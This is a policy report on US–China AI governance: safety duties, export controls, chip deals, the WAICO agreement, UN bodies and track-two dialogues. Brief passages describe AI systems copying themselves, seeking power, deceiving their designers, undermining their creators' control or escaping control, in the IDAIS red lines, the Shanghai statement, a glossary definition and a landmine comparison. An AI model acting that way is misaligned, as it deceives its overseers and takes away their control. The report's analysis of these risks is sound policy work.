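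The argument from past responsibility applies least well to AI. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while a closed model its developer has retired is no longer a danger. Open-weight models do accumulate, because nobody can recall every copy, but China has released more of the leading ones. The argument from ability is more convincing, since American companies have more chips and more people to test models. The need to develop is a good reason to ask less of Laos, but it hardly excuses China, whose best model is three months behind the frontier.

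Exempting the follower is also more dangerous in AI than it may seem. Suppose each country has a 5% chance per year of releasing a catastrophic model, independently of the other. The combined risk is 9.75%. If the leader alone cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls to about 6%. That is a large improvement and a good reason for the leader to start, but nothing the leader does to its own models can bring the total below the follower's 5%. If both countries cut their risk to 1%, the total is about 2%. Some duties therefore have to apply to both countries, including tests for the worst dangers and warnings about incidents that cross borders, while others could differ.

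| | Leader, now the United States | Follower, now China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Look for new dangers first and tell the follower what to test for | Run those tests before releasing a model of similar ability |
| Pace | Delay a model that fails | Not use the delay to overtake |
| Release | Protect closed weights from theft | Hold back open weights that fail |
| Cost | Pay more for shared testing tools | Contribute staff and test results |

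The leader needs the follower to promise not to overtake it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" for the United States and the world. A permanent promise would lock in the American lead, which Beijing rejects, so the promise should last only as long as the delay.

The duties should also depend on what a country's models can do, not on a list of countries. The climate convention used lists, and China was still treated as a developing country after it became the largest emitter. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for developed countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against such an arrangement, and the United States never ratified the protocol. With AI duties based on capability, China would take on the leader's duties if its models became the most capable.

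The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, may be a better model. Developing countries had to phase out most of the same chemicals as everyone else, but they had ten more years to do it and received money for the extra cost. For AI, the extra time would have to be months.

Neither government has proposed such a division. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that China had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint, which amounts to asking more of the leader. Bessent treats the American lead as leverage, whereas Yan Xuetong would expect the leader to bind itself first. In May Bessent doubted that there would be talks at all if China were ahead, and said that the United States would set its own best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's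 *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

### Training places and free models

Most countries build no frontier models, but they bear some of the danger and want a share of the benefits. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, along with cooperation centers for ASEAN and the African Union. If China divided the places evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, each country would get seven or eight a year, which is useful but small. The training would help safety most if some trainees learned to test models, because their governments could then examine an imported model without relying on Beijing or Washington.

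Aid also brings influence. The United States competes for it in the same countries but relies more on sales. In July 2025 Trump ordered a program to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications.

China's larger contribution is its open-weight models, which Xi presents as a public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Weights published on the internet fit this definition well. A hospital in Kenya can adapt a Chinese model to a local language, and no foreign company can cut off its access. Researchers can also study the model's safety without asking permission. But the hospital still needs chips to run the model, and these are scarce and expensive.

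The features that make open weights a public good also make them dangerous, because a developer can't make them available to hospitals without also making them available to terrorists. Only a company with a closed model can shut down a criminal's account or fix a weakness for every user at once.

Defenders of open weights reply that closed American models usually gain a dangerous ability first, so an open release adds little risk. In hacking, open models follow about six months later, which gives banks and power companies time to repair their software with the closed models before everyone has an open model that can find the same flaws. That delay doesn't protect people against pathogens, because nobody can fix the weaknesses in human immune systems so quickly. Open release is therefore easier to defend for some abilities than for others, and developers could test for the most dangerous ones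 before deciding whether to release a model.

Commercial motives matter as well. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese companies earn little from text models at home and look abroad for growth. Company leaders told the researchers the government was not pressing companies to close their models, despite reports that it might restrict foreign access.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must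 register listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. The details partly support this. A company that offers its model through a website can watch for criminal use, so it makes sense for a safety rule to control copies of a model more tightly than access to it. But the same rule would suit a government that wanted to keep know-how at home while its companies kept selling services abroad.

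Officials' licensing decisions will be better evidence of the controls' purpose than the text. The purpose is safety if officials refuse to license models that fail tests for hacking or biological weapons, whoever the buyer is, and competition if they approve such models for friendly countries but refuse harmless ones to rivals. Either way, a licensing office could make an international agreement easier to carry out, because Beijing would have a legal means of stopping a dangerous release.

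### Chips for safety

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes a "chips for safety" deal in which Washington would ease export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. The best argument for it is that China needs a reason to sign. It would also meet Zhao's test, since both sides would gain. Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin and colleagues that laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners on testing.

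Washington may also have more to trade now than it will later. Chinese engineers described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the best, and Chinese companies still train most frontier models on foreign chips rented through partners abroad. But according to projections in the US Congress, China will be making chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 by 2028. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect further controls only to speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls will become less useful to Washington in bargaining.

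Singer rejects the deal, and considers any grand bargain to ease competition in AI neither realistic nor desirable. This is his own view, as Carnegie takes no institutional positions. He would instead have the two sides compare testing methods, while withholding sensitive details, such as specialist biological knowledge, that could increase the danger. He thinks both countries now take extreme risks seriously, and cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks. He gives few direct reasons for rejecting a bargain, but his alternative implies that if China wants safer models for its own sake, Washington doesn't have to offer anything in exchange for them.

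Some objections are stronger than the ones Singer spells out. Chips are useful as soon as they arrive, while a promise about safety may take years to check. Most of the chips would also go to work other than safety. If a laboratory used 5% of its computing for safety tests, 95 of every 100 extra chips would go to making its models more capable or serving its customers.

Payment can also reward the wrong behavior. Under the Kyoto Protocol, refrigerant factories in China and elsewhere earned credits for destroying a greenhouse gas they produced as waste. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, which gave factories a reason to keep producing it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. A country that expected chips in return for safety tests would have a similar reason to put off tests it would otherwise have run.

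A smaller trade would avoid some of these problems. Washington could let Chinese developers use American chips at a data center in a third country, but only to test open-weight models. The developers would reveal few secrets, because the weights would be public anyway, and the operator could cut off access if they used the chips for something else. This would not satisfy Beijing's wish for more computing power, so Washington could get only a modest promise in return.

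Neither version looks close to happening. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks on the alert system left out chip controls. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports new American curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit. But the two governments agreed on the incident channel without a deal on chips, so China does not demand something in return for every form of cooperation.

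### Bargaining, gifts and rank

Any theory of bargaining would predict most of this. Rivals exchange warnings because both would suffer from a mistaken war, the weaker side wants something in return for accepting limits, and both use aid to win over other countries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made an argument that Schelling could have made when he told Lim and Kok that the alert system requires both countries to acknowledge that they are vulnerable, but does not require strategic trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, was closer to Qin Yaqing when he said that the substance would come only after the two sides had built trust.

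Relational ideas are more helpful in explaining why a small gesture might matter. The request that Graylin and colleagues heard most often from the Chinese was for Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, which the Chinese described as a small concession for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing. Shih Chih-yu would call this a gift that confirms the relationship. But the companies would also profit from it, and the request left out Huawei, which regards its listing as permanent. Removing Huawei would be the most symbolic gesture, so the Chinese seem to have asked for what they thought they could get.

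A hierarchical order would require the stronger country to accept a loss without compensation, which ordinary bargaining theory would not predict. Neither country has clearly done this in AI. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's training places fulfill a duty of the strong toward the weak, but they cost little and win friends. The new export licenses could be a harder test if Beijing had to choose between keeping a valuable model at home and sharing it with poor countries that could offer nothing in return.

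## International institutions for AI: the UN and the Shanghai organization

Nearly every country is exposed to dangerous AI models, but only the American and Chinese governments take part in the talks on the incident channel. Other governments have a say mainly through the United Nations and, since July 2026, through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. What such a body can achieve depends largely on who may join, who decides, what members must do, and who checks that they do it.

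The organization that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful comparison. Any state may join. Members try to decide by consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote if that fails. They must declare their relevant chemical plants and destroy any chemical weapons, and international inspectors check that they have. No existing AI body imposes similar duties on its members or has similar inspectors.

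### The Shanghai agreement

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analyzed it article by article. The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it, so WAICO did not legally exist when Xi welcomed its establishment on 17 July. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia published its acceptance on 18 November, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). Unless another state has since ratified the agreement, it needs one more ratification to enter into force.

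The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of them: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). No member of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, has signed. India hasn't either, though its BRICS partners Brazil, Russia and South Africa have. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, attributes India's absence partly to Pakistan's membership.

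Every member has a seat on the Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can meet only if two-thirds of the members attend. It decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus has failed, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If the original 29 were members, at least 20 would have to attend, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14 votes, not the 13 that Magliveras calculates. Magliveras also calculates that a single vote could carry a decision if there were only three members, but two would have to attend and both would have to agree, unless one abstained and so did not count as voting.

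If all 38 members attended and voted, a proposal would need 26 votes to pass. China could not block it alone, but the 13 African members could by voting against it together. Beijing has therefore accepted less power to block proposals than it would have under the pure consensus it has proposed for global AI rules.

The agreement covers only civilian AI. One of WAICO's four purposes is to jointly address the risks of AI and promote safe, secure and trustworthy systems. Its six functions focus much more on development than on safety. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help build members' capacity, coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage joint science and open-source work, promote global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organizations. None of these functions specifically involves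 testing models, reporting incidents or inspecting laboratories.

The only concrete duty Magliveras discusses is paying an annual contribution. China Central Television (2026), the state broadcaster, reported at the signing that membership would not put "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. That wording leaves room for some limits later, but a member that disliked them could leave with a year's notice.

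The Council will set members' contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten plus an extra one for the least developed countries. It may also consider members' ability to pay. WAICO can earn money from its projects and accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves the donations and they do not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore become a major donor. The Council could refuse the money, but members hoping for training or computing power would have little reason to refuse it.

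### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN has separated scientific evidence on AI from political discussion. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel still has two members from the United States and two from China.

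The panel's first report, presented in July, warned that policymakers need scientific evidence but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Tanner and colleagues. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's work. Their choice makes it easier for rival governments to accept the findings. But the panel has no power to enter laboratories, so it may learn of a new danger only after a developer has disclosed it.

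The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's political forum on AI. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all 193 UN members, as well as companies, scientists and campaigners. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI. China has been more supportive. It has joined a UN network for building AI capacity, Caixin Global reports, and worked with Zambia to promote AI capacity building at UN headquarters.

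The consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on development therefore matches what many governments ask for. These governments may still care about safety, since a country that can't afford chips or engineers can hardly test an imported model.

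### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has few members but more technical ability than either UN body. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested the same models in several languages and compared their methods, much as the United States and China might do in parallel testing.

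The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. These agreements give it access that no UN official has, but they are voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another voluntary arrangement, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the government will use that access for the center's tests.

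China was not among the network's founders, and it did not launch CnAISDA, its counterpart to the institutes, until three months after the network's first meeting. Some of CnAISDA's members are laboratories that test models, so the network could invite them to a testing exercise without admitting the Chinese government. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO and could propose that WAICO use the network's methods.

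| | Who may join | Who decides | What members must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Any state the Council admits | All members, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | Pay contributions | No inspectors |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts approved by the General Assembly | The experts | Assess evidence | No inspectors |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nobody, as it makes no binding decisions | Nothing | No inspectors |
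| Network of institutes | Government testing bodies | The members jointly | Nothing binding | Members test models that developers let them use |
| Chemical weapons organization | Any state | All members, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | Declare plants and destroy weapons | International inspectors |

WAICO and the chemical weapons organization have much the same two-thirds voting rule, so the rule does not explain why WAICO has no inspectors. Beijing knows from experience that such a rule can produce stronger checks than it wants. In 2018 the chemical weapons organization's members voted 82 to 24, over Russian and Chinese opposition, to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Beijing probably expects a friendlier majority in WAICO.

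### Equal votes and unequal resources

WAICO's rules fit the idea of sovereign equality better than they fit the other Chinese ideas of order. Each member has an equal voice, any state may apply, and the agreement calls for respect for national sovereignty and the diversity of civilizations. A member that is outvoted in the Council does not have to open its laboratories to anyone.

But members with equal votes can still depend heavily on the host. China houses the Secretariat and will probably provide much of the money. It also offers training, regional cooperation centers and, as Caixin Global notes, an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, all outside WAICO's budget. In *How US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin compares the likely result with the debts that some countries owe for Belt and Road projects.

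The seriousness of this dependence will vary with what China supplies. A ministry that relies on a Chinese cloud service, or on Chinese engineers to maintain its data center, is in a much weaker position after a quarrel with Beijing than one that has downloaded an open-weight model. WAICO could reduce the danger by training local engineers and helping members buy from several suppliers.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing in 2016, is an encouraging precedent in some ways. China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which need 75%. The United States stayed out, but Britain, France and Germany joined. The bank has lending standards similar to the World Bank's and has financed many projects with it. But its Canadian communications chief resigned in 2023 and alleged that Communist Party members dominated the bank, which the bank denied.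 China has less formal power in WAICO, but WAICO also lacks the rich democracies that helped shape the bank's standards.

Under Yan Xuetong's idea of humane authority, China would have to do more than give aid and act before other states do, for instance by giving outside testers its best unreleased models. The known terms of the agreement place no special restraint on China. But China's aid resembles the duties of a strong state toward weaker ones, so WAICO may be hierarchical in its resources, though not in its rules.

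Qin Yaqing's idea of a relational order would lead us to expect regular meetings, few fixed duties and freedom to keep other partners. WAICO offers all three, but a government that simply wanted many members quickly would offer them too. How China treats members with close ties to Washington will be better evidence. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, in June 2026 and signed WAICO's agreement three weeks later. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that countries are managing several dependencies rather than choosing a side.

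Kazakhstan's president has also offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office. If Beijing accepts, it will show some tolerance for members' other partnerships. If it instead makes aid conditional on leaving Pax Silica, WAICO will look much more like a hierarchy.

### Development body, rival rule-maker or home for safety rules

Judging by its functions, WAICO looks most like a development body for the Global South. In November the foreign ministry again emphasized practical cooperation and capacity-building. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly combines the AI aid that China was already giving to individual countries into one institution. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarize called it more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said few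 African countries had taken part, but ten of the 29 original signatories were African.

Other observers see a rival to Western rule-making. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) finds that Beijing has moved from exporting infrastructure and technical standards to trying to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) likewise argues that China wants to set the rules for AI now that its models are catching up. Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk expect the spread of Chinese standards to make it easier for Chinese companies to sell abroad and costlier for American ones.

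Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, also writing for CEIAS, objects to WAICO on political grounds. He argues that it can be influential without replacing existing institutions, by training officials and building networks that make state control of information seem normal. Its members, he says, can then promote that approach at the UN. This is plausible, given how much political content Chinese regulators include under AI safety. But several members, such as Brazil and South Africa, have their own democratic institutions and courts, and could accept China's help with AI without adopting its rules on speech.

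China's record in other fields gives some reason to doubt that WAICO's members will simply adopt its rules. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* says that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but won little support even from countries that wanted binding rules. WAICO's 38 members make up only about a fifth of the UN's membership. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's population and territory, but China alone accounts for a large share of those people.

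Blablová thinks Chinese norms may spread more through the models and infrastructure countries install than through documents. A hospital that adopts a Chinese model also adopts its developer's choices about what the model should refuse, unless someone changes them. If Blablová is right, WAICO could be both a development body and a rival rule-maker.

WAICO could also be used to set safety rules. Its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a group to test models. China's standards body TC260 already wants WAICO to help coordinate work on catastrophic risks. At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for mutually recognized governance standards, including standards for testing models. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behavior than comparable Western ones. Members that use those models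 would benefit directly if WAICO pressed Chinese developers to fix this weakness.

| Reading | Conduct that would support it | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Development body | Most spending goes to skills and computing that members control | Projects mainly promote Chinese products |
| Rival rule-maker | The Council adopts Chinese standards and members defend them as a bloc at the UN | Members split, or adopt standards from existing international bodies |
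| Home for safety rules | Independent testers publish results, including failures by Chinese models | After several years there are still no tests or shared incident reports |

WAICO's choice of staff will be early evidence of whether it is meant to work on safety. It had not settled its leadership when SESEC described it. A Secretariat of diplomats and trade promoters could organize training but could not evaluate a frontier model. A technical director from Brazil or Malaysia, with authority to publish results that embarrass a Chinese company, would make it much more convincing that WAICO is meant to work on safety.

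### Governing frontier AI without the United States

WAICO can't govern American frontier laboratories while the United States stays outside it. The organization has no right to enter the laboratories, and its members don't control the main companies that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. President Trump's opposition to global AI rules makes American membership unlikely for now. The United States could still attend as an observer if the Council agreed, and American officials could then follow technical work without accepting any duties.

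AI rules that the United States does not join could still change what other countries buy and use, much as the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines did. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and it did not get rid of their stockpiles, but it encouraged many other countries to destroy their mines and helped to shrink the legal trade. AI rules without the United States would do less about a dangerous training run in California, because an AI system that escaped control there could affect people in countries that had never bought it.

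WAICO's members have some influence as customers. They could agree to require any company, American or Chinese, to pass a common test before selling a model to their governments or hospitals. A large market such as Brazil or Indonesia could give companies a reason to comply. But several smaller members have little money to spend, and a company could decide to do without their business.

Chinese open-weight models are a more promising place to start. WAICO includes China, which releases most of the leading ones, and many of the countries likely to use them. If China agreed to withhold any open model that failed a test for dangerous help with pathogens, the whole world would benefit, including the United States. Beijing could impose such a rule without WAICO, but an international test would let foreigners see the results and let other members object if China made an exception for a favored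 company.

### Whether others would accept a two-power deal

Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Any limit that the United States and China negotiated alone would face this objection. But participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarize doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

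Most countries would gain from a deal that made frontier models safer, and they have no frontier laboratories to slow down. They could still object if the deal gave the United States and China permanent control over access to advanced AI, or let the two governments decide in secret which dangers to tell other countries about.

The negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how leading powers can win other states' consent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states accepted unequal duties partly because they then obtained stronger promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Many now complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their commitments.

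For AI, the two powers could offer to warn any country affected by an incident, share the tests they used, and let others review the arrangement after a few years. They could also invite the UN panel to assess whether the limits still addressed the most serious dangers. With these offers, they would concede much less than if they gave every country a veto over the limits.

A deal between the United States and China would in practice need support from both American partners and WAICO members. A Chinese or American company could evade a limit by training a model abroad, for example in Malaysia, a WAICO member with a large and growing cluster of data centers in the state of Johor. Washington and Beijing would need Malaysia's government to admit inspectors or at least report large training runs. The Netherlands and South Korea, American partners that don't belong to WAICO, would matter for controls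 on chip production.

The UN's Global Dialogue is the only AI forum where all these governments have a seat. It meets next in New York in May 2027, the last session the General Assembly has authorized so far.

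## What unofficial dialogues have recorded

Unlike delegates at the UN's Global Dialogue, who speak for their governments, experts in track-two talks speak only for themselves. Some of the Chinese experts have gone much further than Chinese diplomats, signing calls for international audits and for ways to check what other countries claim about their AI. Other Chinese participants, mostly foreign policy scholars, ask for little more than emergency contacts and a clearer vocabulary.

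### How the talks work

Organizers decide who attends the unofficial dialogues, and a small circle of people and funders has shaped much of the record. Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, now runs the meetings with local hosts, which in Shanghai included an institute that Yao heads. An older series on AI and national security began in 2019. Brookings, a Washington think tank, brings the American team, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) brings the Chinese one. The Berggruen Institute has helped pay for that series and also co-hosted an IDAIS meeting.

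David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the older series, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can explore ideas there while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for a 100-hour discussion or a 50-page study, but they can borrow the results or ignore them.

Privacy makes this possible, but it also limits what is recorded. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, both teams deliberately kept a low profile, partly to help their governments gain confidence in talking directly. The list of Chinese team members in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) ends with a few "who prefer not to be identified". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a Shanghai workshop on early warning of AI crises, held under the Chatham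 House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A joint statement also includes only what every signatory could accept, so readers can't tell who resisted a sentence or which proposals were dropped before the final draft.

### Five statements by scientists

IDAIS has issued a statement after each of its five meetings. The statements differ most in who would check whom.

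| Meeting | Signatories at Chinese institutions | Main proposals | Who would check whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | 4 | Register powerful models; shut down any that cross red lines | Governments and independent auditors check developers |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 | Five red lines | An international audit checks each country's regulations |
| Venice, September 2024 | 11 | Emergency plans; proof of safety before deployment; research on verification | Auditors check developers, and states may one day check each other |
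| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 | "Verifiable" red lines; models that are safe by design | An international body coordinates verification |
| London, April 2026 | At least 2 | Testing and delayed release of models with dangerous hacking abilities; screening of DNA orders | Leading countries test frontier models themselves |

The four at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, were Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), asked governments to make developers register powerful models, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centers. It also called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If a system crossed a red line, someone would have to shut down every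 copy, which is practically impossible once strangers have downloaded the weights. All checking would take place within each country. The English version states the signatories' belief that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades, but the Chinese version states their belief that it will.

Fu Ying and Xue Lan joined in Beijing, as did the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that AI systems must not do:

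- copy or improve themselves without human approval and help
- seek undue power
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own
- mislead their designers or regulators about any of these

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception are very strict because they concern what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. By the time of the London meeting, frontier models could already carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks, so some may well have crossed the line on cyberattacks. The Beijing signatories had called for enforcement but had not named anyone to decide when a model had crossed a line.

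The signatories wanted to enforce the lines by making each country's access to world markets depend on an international audit of its AI regulations. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed this proposal to use trade as pressure, although Beijing condemns Washington for doing so. The same audit would apply to every country. Auditors who looked only at the regulations could approve a country that was secretly breaking them.

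IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, has the most detailed position on verification. The signatories, who again included Fu and Xue, wanted governments and philanthropists to fund methods for checking developers' claims without exposing their secrets. These could include independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips. States might later use them to check each other's safety claims and declarations of large training runs. But the statement is cautious and does not ask governments to admit inspectors. Ten months later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips, so mechanisms in chips would need a great deal of joint design before Beijing trusted them.

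The Shanghai signatories included a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the research body under the industry ministry. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to the organizers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The summary does not mention a right to enter laboratories. Concordia AI points out that earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, while this one warned that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their creators' control.

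In London the scientists turned to the threat from criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the signatories. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that people with very few resources will gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. It calls for thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, set by a "legal compact" rather than by voluntary promises alone. It does not address how states could verify each other's conduct.

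This is a retreat from Venice, but the change of subject may explain it. A government has its own reasons to find out whether a model would help terrorists attack its power stations, so other governments need to police it less. It has much weaker reasons to report honestly on a training run that might put it ahead. The London statement also gives the United States and China a "particular responsibility" for coordination. The Chinese text has "special responsibility", which is close to the phrase Beijing uses for the duties of the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals, but here the responsibility also falls on China.

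### Brookings and Tsinghua compare definitions

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams began by discussing weapons, and by April 2024 they had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, recall that the discussions advanced only haltingly between 2019 and 2024 because of growing strategic differences.

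The best-known result is a glossary. By February 2023, CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two sides had worked out joint interpretations of 25. Each team published its own glossary, although China Daily calls the result a shared one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains only the American definitions, which are unofficial, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains Chinese ones. Dong Ting, a CISS scholar who took part, told China Daily that the purpose was to understand why the two sides defined terms differently as well as to agree on definitions.

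The teams later moved on to dangers from AI itself. In February 2025 they exchanged 20 terms about risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American glossary's definition of loss of control is close to that of AI safety researchers: a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it is misaligned or can deceive them.

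Its definition of catastrophic risk is much less useful. It covers only events that permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, 20% is about 68 million people, so an AI-designed disease that killed or permanently injured 60 million Americans but left the country's infrastructure and environment intact would not qualify. If two governments used this definition to decide which incidents to report, they would almost never have to report one.

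More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026) lists the topics discussed, which were terms related to loss of control, ways to rank risks, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological security, and the use of alignment to prevent loss of control. In Munich two years earlier, the teams had discussed how to define weapons systems and lethality. The account gives no conclusions, so it is not clear whether the two sides now mean the same thing by loss of control. This matters for the incident channel, which the American and Chinese governments have described in different terms.

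### Other series

In November 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association held a biosecurity dialogue in Beijing. In a joint statement that NTI published, they called for more cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) runs a dialogue on the digital economy that covers chips, AI and mobile networks. It published both delegations' names and their recommendations. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that another track-two meeting on AI took place in Thailand within days of the official talks of May 2024.

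Misuse by non-state actors comes up in most of these dialogue series. It is probably the easiest danger for rivals to discuss, because neither has to accuse the other.

### Verified limits or narrow steps

Chinese computer scientists have signed the more ambitious proposals. Yao signed all five IDAIS statements, including the one about states eventually checking each other's training runs. None of the five sets a numerical cap on computing power, though the Venice signatories wanted an international system to eventually prevent the development of catastrophically dangerous models. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who are not computer scientists, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Fu again urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

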